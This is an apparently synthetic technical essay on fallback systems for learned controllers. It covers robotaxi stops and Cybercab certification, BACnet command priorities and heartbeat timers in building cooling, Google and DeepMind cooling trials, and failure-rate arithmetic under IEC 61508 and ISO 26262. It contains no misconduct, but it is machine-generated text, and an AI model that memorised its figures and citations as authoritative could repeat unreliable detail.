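Operators treat stopping as the cautious response when the software is uncertain. A stationary car cannot run anyone over, and stopping gives a helper time to look at the scene. The overall safety record gives this policy some support. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew.

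Critics reply that stopping moves the risk onto other people. According to Koopman, Cruise was already in conflict with San Francisco before the 2023 crash because its cars had obstructed emergency crews and caused congestion. Crash rates do not measure delays to ambulances. Smith adds that firefighters and police who deal with stopped robotaxis are in effect subsidising the companies.

The harm grows quickly with the length of the stop. Suppose a road with two lanes in one direction carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, and a stopped car closes one lane, leaving room for 1,200 an hour. The queue behind it grows by five vehicles a minute, reaching ten vehicles after two minutes and 150 after half an hour. At 7 metres per vehicle, those 150 fill both lanes for about 500 metres.

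The operators are right about a single car that stops briefly on a slow street. Their argument is much weaker on fast roads, and weaker still when one event stops many cars, because helpers, crews and emergency services then all fall behind. A developer who counts a stop as safe should therefore state how long it will last and how many cars could stop at once.

A truck that stops outside the traffic lanes can still be in danger. A truck 2.6 metres wide on a 3-metre motorway shoulder has 40 centimetres to spare, so a passing driver who drifts slightly can hit it. With no driver on board to put out warning triangles, the truck needs conspicuous lights of its own and a crew that can arrive quickly.

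Continuing to an exit may be safer than stopping on the shoulder. At a reduced speed of 20 metres per second, the truck would reach an exit 4 kilometres away in just over three minutes, while a repair crew might take two hours to reach it on the shoulder. The truck can do this only if it can still brake and steer reliably and would stay under control if a second fault occurred on the way. Duplicate hardware is therefore valuable for trucks mainly because it lets them reach a truck stop after more faults instead of stopping on the shoulder.

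### Cars without a wheel or pedals

Waymo's cars are conventional models with added sensors and computers, so a crew member can get in and drive a stalled one away. Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. According to *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích*, on the Czech news site Centrum.cz, an emergency button stops the car at once and connects the passenger to an operator. The button lets passengers stop a car that is behaving dangerously, but not move it out of a live lane afterwards.

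A Cybercab has no pedals or steering wheel, so a driver's muscle power cannot back up its electronics. After a fault, it depends entirely on its automatic systems to brake and steer. Texas requires operators of driverless vehicles to ensure that the vehicles can reach a minimal risk condition.

Tesla began commercial service with the Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Tesla had certified an estimated 1,000 of the cars (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the agency checks them only afterwards. NHTSA is examining whether Tesla treated some federal standards as inapplicable because the car has no manual controls. Opening the investigation does not mean the agency has found a violation.

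Centrum.cz's *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala* reports that NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions on 10 September. The brake standard is the most difficult for Tesla because it requires a foot control. The agency also asked whether Tesla fitted a temporary wheel and pedals for the certification tests and then removed them. Tesla had until 30 October to answer, according to the Italian site Virgilio's *Elon Musk alza l'asticella ancora una volta*.

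Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, instead obtained a federal exemption from parts of eight standards for its own vehicles without manual controls. The exemption limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026) reports that NHTSA is also rewriting its rules on parts such as brake pedals and mirrors, to remove what it regards as unnecessary barriers to purpose-built robotaxis. The exemption and the investigation both concern compliance with vehicle standards, and neither directly tests whether a car can find a safe place to stop after its main computer fails.

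Early crash data provide little evidence about how safely cars stop with no driver on board. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần*, a Vietnamese report on NHTSA figures from 16 November, counts eight Cybercab crashes. Four involved driverless cars in Austin moving at less than 5 mph, and injured nobody. The other four involved test cars with a steering wheel and a supervising driver, one travelling at 53 mph. Tesla withheld the descriptions of those four as confidential business information, so outsiders cannot tell whether a fallback operated.

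Tesla plans to deliver the first Cybercabs to private customers by the end of 2026, but expects to keep most of the early cars in its own fleet. A fleet operator can send a crew to a stalled car and pay helpers to watch over it. If a privately owned Cybercab stops on a motorway at night, the owner can't steer it onto the shoulder because it has no steering wheel, and will depend on whatever remote assistance and recovery service Tesla provides.

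## Building control: limits, local control and interlocks

In most buildings, the fallback for an AI controller is the building management system, which is already on site. A driverless car that stops on a motorway, by comparison, may wait hours for a crew. Below the building management system are the small controllers inside each chiller and fan, and below those are switches that cut the power to a motor regardless of what the software commands.

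### One command on its way to a chiller

Suppose a faulty learned controller sends a chiller a water temperature setpoint of 2°C in a plant that normally supplies water at 7°C. This wastes electricity, and at worst the water freezes inside the chiller and bursts its tubes.

The system first checks the command against a range of permitted setpoints, the target values for lower-level controllers. In trials at two commercial sites, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, allowed chiller setpoints from 40°F to 52°F (4.4°C to 11.1°C). Clamping a 2°C command to that range raises it to 4.4°C.

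The building management system then applies its own checks. In Luo and colleagues' trials, it could modify a command before passing it to the equipment. For example, it might lower the setpoint by no more than 1°C every ten minutes, or block a command to start a chiller whose water pump is off. These checks run on a different computer from the learned controller, so a crash or configuration error in one does not necessarily affect the other.

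The chiller's own controller measures the water temperature and adjusts the compressor to reach the setpoint. It also limits the motor current and delays a restart after a stop. The learned controller chooses only the setpoint, so the chiller keeps regulating the water temperature even if new setpoints stop arriving.

The last layer is the hardwired interlock. A freeze cut-out opens an electrical contact when the water gets close to freezing, perhaps at 3°C. A high-pressure cut-out does the same when the refrigerant pressure rises too far, for example because a cooling tower fan has failed and the chiller cannot get rid of its heat. Each contact is part of the circuit that keeps the compressor's power switch closed, so no software command can run the compressor while it is open. Many cut-outs also need a manual reset, so somebody has to visit the machine and can look for the cause.

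An interlock that protects a machine can also stop the service the machine provides. In a server hall, a high-pressure cut-out protects the compressor by shutting it down, which also stops the cooling. The limits in the control layers above the interlock therefore have to keep the plant well away from the pressure at which the cut-out trips.

Some learned controllers operate without local control. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hotel system that sets the position of each chilled-water valve directly, from 0% to 100%. If its commands stop and a valve stays at 40%, nothing opens the valve further when the afternoon sun warms the room. If the system had sent a room setpoint of 24°C instead, a local thermostat would still open the valve. The system limits each valve to a change of 10 percentage points every five minutes, so a mistaken command to close a valve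 from 60% takes half an hour to complete. It also has a rule-based controller as a fallback, which matters more here than in a system that only sends setpoints.

### How BACnet decides between commands

The learned controller, the fixed rules and an operator may send different commands to the same fan. Many buildings settle such conflicts through BACnet, a communication standard for building equipment. OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization* describes the method, which gives each commandable point 16 slots, numbered from 1 (the highest priority) to 16. A command stays in its slot until something replaces or clears it, and the equipment follows the command in the highest-priority filled slot. If all 16 are empty, it uses a stored value called the relinquish default.

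Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* assigns levels 1 and 2 to life safety, level 5 to critical equipment and level 8 to a human operator. Each project can assign levels 9 to 14 as it chooses. Johnson Controls' *Command Priority Levels* puts schedules at level 15. An engineer can therefore place the learned controller at level 10, where it ranks below the operator but above ordinary rules such as schedules. The table shows the speed of one fan under this arrangement, using invented values and a relinquish default of 60%.

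| Situation | Level 5: equipment protection | Level 8: operator | Level 10: learned controller | Level 15: rules | Fan speed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal running | Empty | Empty | 55% | 70% | 55% |
| Operator intervenes | Empty | 80% | 55% | 70% | 80% |
| Freeze protection acts | 0% | 80% | 55% | 70% | 0% |
| Only the rules remain | Empty | Empty | Empty | 70% | 70% |
| No commands remain | Empty | Empty | Empty | Empty | 60% |

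The rules keep calculating and writing their command while the learned controller is active. When the slot at level 10 becomes empty, the rules' current value applies immediately, so nobody has to start a backup program.

This works only for points that have a priority array. Siemens warns that a new command to any other point overwrites the old value. If the learned controller has replaced a setpoint of 7°C with 11°C, clearing the command does not restore the old setpoint, so the fallback must write 7°C again. Similarly, if two programs use the same priority level, the latest command replaces the earlier one.

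Manufacturers also assign priority levels differently. Beckhoff's building software puts plant safety at level 3 and a switch on the equipment at level 7, one step above a remote operator. All these priorities exist only in software, so a command labelled "life safety" depends on a working controller, unlike a hardwired cut-out.

### Stale commands and heartbeat timers

BACnet commands persist, which causes a well-known fault. If the learned controller crashes while its fan command is 55%, that value stays at level 10 and keeps blocking the rules below it. The fan then runs at 55% through the night and into the next hot afternoon.

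A device releases a slot by writing an empty value, called null, at the same priority, as Chipkin's *BACnet* explains. A crashed controller cannot do this, so engineers have the learned controller change a counter in the building management system at every cycle. If the counter does not change for, say, 15 minutes, a local program clears level 10. This is the heartbeat timer described earlier, except that it also removes the old command. The program should run on the same local device as the slots it clears, because a network failure that cuts off the learned controller could also block a clearing command sent from another device.

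The timer has to clear every point the learned controller commands. The system in Luo and colleagues' trials had 12 outputs, including chiller temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use. If the timer missed only the pump flow, the rules would run the chillers with a flow the learned controller had chosen for different conditions. Reading all the points back after a handover would reveal the mistake.

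People also leave stale commands in place. A technician may set a valve to 100% at level 8 for a test and forget to release it. The learned controller and the rules then both keep sending commands that have no effect. Siemens says that on one range of its controllers, a manual command at level 8 and the default value survive a power cut, while commands at all other levels are lost. In 2008, Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value* noted that the standard did not require a device to record who had issued a command. Without such a record, staff have to work out where an unexplained value came from.

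A forgotten override can also cause errors in a controller that learns from its own results. If the controller records a valve setting of 30% while the override holds the valve at 100%, it learns the effect of 100% as if it were the effect of 30%. Ali and colleagues avoid this by storing the command the equipment carried out, whoever issued it.

Schneider Electric documents a related fault in which a programmer had left a fixed value connected at level 16. When an operator released an override, the equipment took that value instead of returning to normal control. Testing the override without releasing it would not have revealed the fault.

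The relinquish default needs the same attention. Siemens requires an "equipment-safe" default for each output of those controllers, which for a fan might be "off". An "off" default protects the fan but not the servers in a server hall, so the default there should keep the air moving, as with the chilled-water valve described earlier.

### Google's data centres

Google's AI system for cooling its own data centres combined most of these parts. It began in 2016 as a program that recommended settings to operators, who decided whether to apply them. The operators found this too much work and asked for a way to get similar energy savings without it. By August 2018, when Gamble and Gao described it, the system controlled the cooling at several sites directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks in the cloud predicted how possible actions would affect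 energy use and temperature. Google listed eight safety mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | Removes actions in which the system has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | Checks each action in the cloud and again at the site |
| Continuous monitoring | Detects violations of the safety limits |
| Constant communication | Keeps the cloud system and the site in contact |
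| Automatic failover | Moves to a neutral state after a violation |
| Smooth transfer | Prevents sudden changes during a failover |
| Rules and heuristics | Run the plant when the learned controller is off |
| Human override | Takes precedence over any command from the learned controller |

Google checked actions against two lists of limits. Operators wrote the list applied in the cloud, and the control system at the site had another. The second check guards against a corrupted message or a cloud fault, but it would not help if the same limit were wrong in both lists. Google used the confidence estimate only to reject actions, so an action with too high an estimate still had to pass both checks.

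MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) said the system managed the cooling "all by itself". In Google's own account, Gamble and Gao write that operators supervised the system and could leave AI control at any time, which returned the plant to the local rules. They do not report how often the operators or the automatic failover returned the plant to those rules.

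Google kept the system within a narrower operating range than the plant allowed, accepting smaller savings for the sake of safety and reliability. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Google reported at the time that the improvement in energy used per unit of cooling rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Over the same period, the training data grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million.

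The gain was measured against the sites' performance before AI control, so changes in weather, equipment or computing load could account for part of it. The better-known figure of 40% is for the earlier recommendation system. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that other researchers criticised that figure because it had not been peer reviewed and nobody could reproduce it.

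Google now says much less about the controller, and its current page on data centre sustainability, *Driving sustainable innovation for society*, does not mention it. The page gives an average power usage effectiveness of 1.09 for 2025, meaning that cooling, power distribution and other overheads used 9% as much energy as the computers. The average in an industry survey that Google cites was 1.54. Efficient buildings and mild climates also lower power usage effectiveness, so it cannot be used to measure the learned controller's contribution. Google's interest has continued, as a senior engineer discusses using AI to optimise cooling plants in a later episode of its engineering podcast, *The One With Data Centers and Peter Pellerzi*.

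### Trials in commercial buildings

Luo and colleagues, of DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, give a far more detailed account of a similar system. They tested it on a university's chiller plant and on a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Cooling demand varies more there than in a Google data centre. The controller also had more equipment to manage, and its decisions included how many chillers and pumps to run.

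Every five minutes, the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of its 12 settings. It could guarantee 59 limits on the commands, because every combination it generated satisfied them. Another 24 limits applied to measured results, such as water temperature, which the program could only predict. Ten neural networks each predicted the results for the next 15 minutes, and the program added the spread of their predictions to the average as a safety margin. If the maximum is 7.2°C and the networks predict an average of 7.0°C with a spread of 0.3°C, the program rejects the combination because the total is 7.3°C.

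The controller usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again after applying a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of cases, or about 14 times a day, it tried a promising but less certain combination to learn from the result.

An imperfect check lets more unsafe commands through when it judges many candidates. Here, the unsafe combinations that get through cool too little, so they are likely to use little energy, and the program is more likely to choose one. The safety margin helps when the networks disagree, but not when all ten make the same mistake.

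Each trial lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's fixed rules ran the plant on alternate days so both faced similar weather. The researchers discarded the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It broke the limits on measured results about as often as the fixed rules did, in some cases because people had set those limits too tight for either controller to meet.

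Trane's rules were a strong baseline because engineers had tuned them for the trials. The learned controller saved the most energy in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days the equipment ran close to its maximum, which left little room for improvement. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, so they provide little evidence about the most demanding weeks of summer. Discarding the two hours after each handover makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out any energy or comfort lost during the change. A controller that often handed back control would save less energy than reported.

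### What went wrong in the trials

Because of sensor drift, the temperature sensors inside the chillers sometimes read about 2°F (1.1°C) higher than the sensor in the shared supply pipe, which the operators used for the limit of 45°F. The AI controller learned to set a chiller to 47°F, which still gave 45°F in the pipe. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful adaptation, and it did save energy, but it also creates a hidden dependence on the faulty sensor. If a technician corrected the sensor, the same setpoint would produce water at 47°F, above the limit, until the controller adapted. Fixed rules that set the chiller to 45°F would waste some energy while the sensor was wrong but would keep the water within the limit after the repair.

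A different failure occurred because some of the facility managers' limits were incompatible. The managers had never needed to write down every restriction in mathematical form. In some cycles, no combination of settings met every limit, so the controller had nothing to send. The engineers then had to work out with Trane which limits were necessary.

Data collected under the old rules was also poor for training. The rules had kept many settings constant, so the networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and load, without accounting for the settings. Luo and colleagues eventually trained only on data from days under the learned controller, although they had about ten times as much from the rules. They also wrote dozens of tests based on known physics, checking, for example, that a model predicted higher energy use for two chillers than for one at low load. They relied on these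 tests when deciding whether to deploy a new model.

Hand-written rules, rather than the networks, set the number of chillers running. To limit wear, a chiller was not to start and stop more than once every two hours, so switching one off required a forecast of cooling demand two hours ahead. The networks' horizon was only 15 minutes.

In the trials, the fixed rules ran the plant by default, and the learned controller took over only after an operator turned on a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learned controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce a command. Either company could also turn the learned controller off. After such a shutdown, Trane had to turn the switch back on by hand, which prevented a faulty controller from repeatedly switching on and off.

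Luo and colleagues mention that the controller was sometimes "kicked out", often because of bad data, but give no count. The alternating schedule produced dozens of planned handovers at each site. These are good evidence that the rules could take over a plant that was running normally, but weaker evidence that they could do so after a sudden failure on the hottest afternoon of the year. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) accepts the trials as real commercial evidence but describes them as two experiments rather than a lasting, widespread deployment.

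### Field trials since then

Most research on learned building control still takes place in simulation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* cites an older survey in which only 11% of studies used a real building. It also describes a newer trial in which Silvestri and colleagues' controller ran for two months in a building cooled through its concrete structure. The controller improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. This type of building tolerates control mistakes well because the mass of concrete slows their effects.

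The data centre results are promising but harder to check. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites savings of 14% to 21% that Zhan and colleagues reported in 2025 from a working data centre. In a March press release, Phaidra (2026), which sells learned controllers, described tests on liquid-cooled AI computers. When a large job starts, thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds. A conventional controller waits until the coolant warms up, which Phaidra says delays its response by three to five minutes. Phaidra's controller measures the electrical power of the racks and starts cooling in under ten seconds. The company reports that this cut temperature overshoots by 75% to 80%, but does not say how often a fallback took over.

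Ali and colleagues have been more cautious at their hotels. As of November 2026, their learned controller runs in shadow mode on 104 units, where the system records the controller's commands without carrying them out. *From Data to Valves* therefore has no figures for savings under live control and no count of fallbacks. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, recommends using shadow mode after tests with real control hardware and before a gradual introduction.

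Shadow mode can reveal absurd commands and software crashes without risk to the occupants, but it cannot show how a room would respond to the commands, because they are not carried out. Ali and colleagues had this problem with a simulator they built from the hotel's records. Valves are usually open when rooms are hot, and for some units the simulator reproduced that correlation instead of the cooling effect of an open valve. They have since replaced the simulator with nightly training on recorded data, and they keep earlier versions of the network so that staff can restore one by copying a file.

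Their design lets a unit go live once it has spent at least five hours in shadow mode and its predicted violation rate is below 40%, or when an operator decides it should. The unit returns to shadow mode automatically when the measured violation rate reaches 60%. Those thresholds may be tolerable for comfort in a hotel room, but a server hall would need to switch back at or before the first serious violation.

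Reported savings need similar caution. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that published figures are not always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator would save. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) states another problem in its title. If a trial lets one office get warmer in summer, for example, some of the heat passes through the walls to neighbouring offices. Their cooling systems then remove that heat, so the drop in energy use metered in the test office overstates the saving.

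### How fast an office and a server hall heat up

The time available after a failure depends mostly on how much heat the room gains for its size. For example, an office floor might gain 30 watts of heat per square metre from people, computers and sun. If the air, furniture and surfaces absorb 100 kilojoules per square metre for each degree of warming, a rough calculation shows that the office warms by about 1.1°C an hour once cooling stops, and takes more than three and a half hours to go from 24°C to 28°C.

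Lin, Zhang and VanGilder model a 720-square-metre hall with 400 kilowatts of equipment in *Data Center Temperature Rise During a Cooling System Outage*, a Schneider Electric white paper. That is 556 watts per square metre, about 18 times the office figure. At first only the air absorbs the heat, and Lin and colleagues put the maximum rise at 5°C a minute or more. The servers and the building then absorb some of the heat, which slows the rise. In a smaller, denser hall with the same load, temperatures in their model become unacceptable everywhere after about five minutes.

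Mission Critical's *Maintaining cooling in a hot crisis* gives similar times. After a power cut, a hall with 5 kilowatts in each cabinet reaches thermal shutdown within three minutes, and one with 10 kilowatts in less than a minute. The temperature limit depends on the server. Equinix's *Top 3 Myths about Data Center Operating Temperatures* (2025) lists a maximum of 30°C for NVIDIA's DGX H100 and H200 and 35°C for a comparable Dell server. If the air enters at 24°C and warms by 5°C a minute, the NVIDIA machines reach their limit in 72 seconds and the Dell server in just over two minutes.

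The office figure and the results for the two modelled halls are calculations, and real rooms will differ. Measurements support part of the method. Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* describes a live test in which engineers cut the mains supply. Simulated and measured water temperatures in the cooling system's thermal stores were within 0.2°C of each other. The comparison did not cover the air in front of every server.

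Backup power for the fans and pumps can greatly delay overheating, because the building still contains cold water and cool surfaces. Upsite cites a Dell paper in which battery power for the fans extended the time before overheating from ten seconds to five minutes in a very dense hall. Chillers can take longer than that to restart. In the larger hall that Lin and colleagues modelled, a generator restored the fans and pumps after one minute, but the chiller needed 12 minutes, and the room stayed too hot until about 17 minutes after the power cut.

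When only the learned controller fails, cooling normally continues, so a 15-minute heartbeat timer may be adequate. The short times apply if the learned controller's last command stopped a pump or a chiller. An engineer can prevent that by programming the local controller to block any command that would stop the last running pump, so that restoring cooling never depends on the timer.

Less is known about servers cooled by liquid piped directly to their processors. ASHRAE, an engineering society whose cooling guidelines are widely used, stated in a request for research proposals that no published data existed on how fast the liquid may safely warm after a failure.

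### When the existing rules are good enough

In an ordinary office, the existing rules are usually an adequate fallback. They cover every season, the staff know them, and they work without a cloud connection. They may use 10% more energy than the learned controller, but running them for a few days a year adds little to the annual energy bill. A late handover might make a room a degree or two too warm.

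Server halls are more demanding, particularly when operators use the learned controller to run closer to the limit. Phaidra expects its customers to raise their water temperature because they no longer need to overcool as a precaution. Suppose the coolant must not exceed 45°C and a conventional controller overshoots by 5°C when a large job starts, so operators set it to 40°C. A learned controller that overshoots by only 1.25°C lets them choose 43.75°C. If it fails and the conventional controller takes over at that setting, the next large job pushes the coolant to 48.75°C. The conventional controller still needs its 5°C margin to be a safe fallback. Operators can restore that margin by lowering the water temperature during the handover, but until the water has cooled they also have to delay large jobs or limit the processors' power.

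Conventional control rules can also have faults that show up in a dense data hall. In *Evaluation of a new data center air-cooling architecture*, Hackenberg and Patterson (2016) tested the cooling of a new computing centre in Dresden with electric heaters before the servers arrived. The original rule for switching off surplus cooling units did not work. Another procedure kept a unit's fan running for three minutes with its water valve closed, which blew warm air towards the racks. After correcting the controls, the team switched off one of the four units at a load of 288 kilowatts, and the other three kept the air at its normal temperature. They advised connecting the cooling controls to battery power at the highest densities. A fallback that has never run at full load is worth testing this way, even if its rules are simple.

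Laboratories and hospitals must control the direction of airflow as well as the temperature. An isolation room for an infectious patient, for example, must draw air in from the corridor. If its exhaust fan removes 500 litres a second and its supply fan delivers 450, the other 50 flow in through the gaps around the door. If a learned controller raises the supply to 520 to cool the room, 20 litres a second flow out towards the corridor, even though each fan is within its own limits. The reversal takes seconds, so a timer that restores the old rules after 15 minutes is far too slow. A dedicated pressure controller should always manage the difference between the supply and exhaust flows. The learned controller can still choose the temperature of the chilled water, as in Luo and colleagues' trial in the building with the clinic.

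Even in an office, the fallback rules can work poorly if they take over a plant in a state they would never have created. For example, a learned controller might stop one of a plant's two 1,000-kilowatt chillers at noon, under a plan to meet the afternoon peak by other means, and then fail 20 minutes later. If the load climbs to 1,300 kilowatts, the rules call for the second chiller, but a limit of one start every two hours, like the one in Luo and colleagues' trials, blocks it for another 100 minutes. The 300-kilowatt shortfall would warm 50 cubic metres of water in the pipes by about 5°C an hour. Since that limit exists to reduce wear, the designer could let the fallback ignore it once, while keeping the shorter restart delay that protects the motor.

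Other problems with handing control back to the rules are harder to spot. The learned controller may have switched the plant to free cooling, in which cold outdoor air cools the water without the compressors, at a temperature where the rules would never use it. The rules may also refer to a sensor that was replaced or a pump that was removed while the learned controller was in charge. Engineers can find such problems by deliberately handing control back from each operating mode and at high load. In Luo and colleagues' trials, control was handed back every other day, though only under the conditions that came up. A working building could run on its old rules for one day a month, which would reduce an average saving of 13% by about 0.4 percentage points.

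## How reliable a fallback must be

A building that runs on its old rules for a day each month shows that those rules still work in ordinary conditions. To decide whether a fallback is good enough, an engineer must also estimate how often the learned controller will need rescuing and how often the fallback will fail at those moments. The rate of dangerous failures is the product of the two:

dangerous failures per hour = rescues needed per hour × probability of failure on demand.

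If a controller needs one rescue per 10,000 hours and the fallback fails once in 100 rescues, the system will have one dangerous failure per million hours. Some of these failures will do no harm, for example when a car drifts into an empty lane.

Engineers can also start from the rate of dangerous failures they will accept and calculate how reliable the fallback must be. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes this for a learned distance sensor, dividing the accepted rate by the rate at which the fallback is needed. If the limit is one dangerous failure per 10 million hours and the controller needs the fallback once every 10,000 hours, the fallback can fail at most once in every 1,000 times it is needed.

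### When one cause disables both

The first calculation assumes that the fallback is no more likely to fail when it is needed than at any other time. If 10% of the cases that need the fallback have a cause that also disables it, such as a power fault, it fails in all of those and in 1% of the rest. Its overall probability of failure is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109, or 10.9%, which makes the rate of dangerous failures about eleven times as high.

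| Rescues with a shared cause | Fallback's failures in other rescues | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 in 100 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 10.9 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 10% | None | 10.0 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 2.0 |

Improving the fallback tenfold barely reduces dangerous failures, while removing nine-tenths of the shared causes cuts them by more than 80%. The fallback's independence can therefore matter more than its quality. For a million cars each driven 300 hours a year, the first two rows of the table correspond to 300 and 3,270 dangerous failures a year.

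A second fallback does not remove the problem. If c is the probability that one cause disables both fallbacks, and q₁ and q₂ are their separate probabilities of failure otherwise, both fail with probability

c + (1 − c)q₁q₂.

Two fallbacks that each fail once in 100 times would both fail once in 10,000 times if their failures were independent. A shared cause that disables both once in 1,000 times raises this to 11 in 10,000. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider's underground experiments, recommends barriers that measure different physical quantities or use different technologies, signal paths or power sources.

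Some shared causes of failure lie outside the equipment. A slippery road, for example, reduces the braking from both of a car's brake units. In a building, the learned controller and its backup may run on computers in the same room, and both can stop if the room's air conditioning fails. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) lists other elements that control and protection systems may share, including logic, utilities, operator displays and management.

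A fallback can also lose its independence when engineers try to improve it. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that if a safety layer uses some of the neural network's outputs, engineers can no longer assume the layer is free of faults. The safety guarantee still holds if the layer uses only outputs that are independent of the function it protects. The monitor described earlier would not meet this condition, because it relies on the controller's own list of objects.

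### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by how often they may fail. It has four grades, called safety integrity levels (SILs), with one scale for functions that seldom have to act and another for functions that act often or all the time.

| Level | Failures when seldom needed | Dangerous failures per hour when needed often |
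|---:|---:|---:|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

The dividing line between the two scales is usually one demand on the fallback a year. If a demand comes once every 10,000 operating hours, a private car driven 300 hours a year needs its fallback about once in 33 years. A cooling plant that runs all year needs it almost once a year, just under the line. A safety filter that corrects commands every few minutes belongs on the hourly scale.

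The scales differ because regular tests can find a hidden fault only if they happen before the controller next needs the fallback. Suppose a fallback breaks down once in ten years. If the controller needs it every week, the breakdown will lead to a dangerous failure within days, so even monthly tests would leave about one dangerous failure every ten years. If the controller needs it once in 30 years, a monthly test will probably find the fault first.

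In the example with shared causes, the fallback's failure rate of 10.9% is too high even for SIL 1. For process plants such as refineries, IEC (2003) advises designers in the related standard IEC 61511 to avoid needing a single function at SIL 4, the highest level, where reasonably practicable, because such performance is hard to achieve and maintain. Engineers can estimate how often worn components fail, but the figures do not capture design errors, which cause a failure every time the triggering conditions occur. IEC acknowledges that engineers can assess many such causes only qualitatively, so a SIL also requires suitable development methods.

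### Counting layers of protection

Process engineers use layers-of-protection analysis to work out which level a safety function needs. They estimate how often something starts a dangerous sequence of events, then reduce that frequency for each independent layer that could stop the sequence. If the result is still above the tolerable frequency, the gap between the two determines how reliable an additional safety function has to be.

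According to the UK's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), a protection layer must be able to prevent the unsafe state without help from other measures. It has to detect the problem, decide what to do and act, so an alarm that nobody answers is not a complete layer. The layer's owner also needs documented evidence that it can do all three.

This method gives ordinary control systems little credit. Under the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, engineers may not assume that such a system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years) unless it meets the standard's requirements. If they count it as a layer of protection, they must assume it fails more than one in ten times it is needed. A 2016 edition, published in Britain as BSI's *BS EN 61511-1* (2017), has replaced the 2003 edition.

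Human response to an alarm receives similarly limited credit. The Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of the IEC's guidance, *IS/IEC 61511-2* (2008), allows at most a tenfold reduction in risk. To claim it, the owner has to document the correct response, train the operator and show that the operator has enough time to act. An operator would earn no credit in a server hall that overheats within a minute, and neither would a Level 2 driver in a test like the one described earlier, in which 28% of drivers crashed.

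Suppose, using invented figures, that about once a year a learned controller sends a command that could raise a chiller's refrigerant pressure until a pipe bursts. The owner will accept one burst in 3,000 years. If the building management system blocks nine of every ten such commands, about one gets through every ten years. If an operator responding to an alarm stops nine of every ten that remain, about one gets through every 100 years. To meet the owner's limit, the high-pressure cut-out may then fail in at most one demand in 30, which is SIL 1.

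If the building management system and the alarm use the same pressure sensor, the engineer should count only one of them as protection. The cut-out must then fail in no more than one demand in 300, which is SIL 2. Similarly, if a faulty sensor caused the learned controller's bad command, the engineer should not count fixed rules that use the same sensor. The Indian edition's example of an independent control loop has its own sensor, controller and valve.

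The guidance also warns against multiplying the risk reduction factors of two similar protection systems. In one of its examples, a system reduces risk by a factor of about 3,300. Two copies would in theory reduce it by a factor of about 11 million, but shared design errors, maintenance mistakes and external events make this unrealistic. The guidance suggests that a simple relay system with a factor of only 130 may be a better partner than a second copy because it works differently. Even then, the combined factor would be somewhat less than the theoretical 430,000.

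The Health and Safety Laboratory considers the method poorly suited to complex systems, in which many failures depend on one another. Automated cars have this problem because one camera image may influence the learned controller, the monitor and the remote helper. Designers who use the method must still name each layer and identify what it shares with the others.

### Splitting a requirement under ISO 26262

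ISO 26262 lets developers divide a safety requirement between two elements. An ASIL D requirement, the most demanding kind, can become two ASIL B requirements if either element can achieve the safety goal alone. Developers can also assign ASIL D to one element and only ordinary quality management to the other.

The second split suits a learned controller in a Simplex design, because the network can remain under ordinary quality management while the simple monitor and backup controller meet ASIL D.

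Both splits require the elements to be sufficiently independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that if they aren't, each must meet the original level. For example, two ASIL B channels that need the same camera would both have to meet ASIL D. Developers test for independence with a dependent-failure analysis, which traces how a single fault could affect both elements.

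A single fault can disable both the learned controller and its backup, either by spreading from one to the other or by affecting both directly. exida, a safety consultancy, explains that "freedom from interference" rules out only faults that spread. Suppose the controller and backup run on one chip, with protected memory that keeps each from overwriting the other's data. A crash in one then leaves the other running, but a failure of the chip's power supply stops both.

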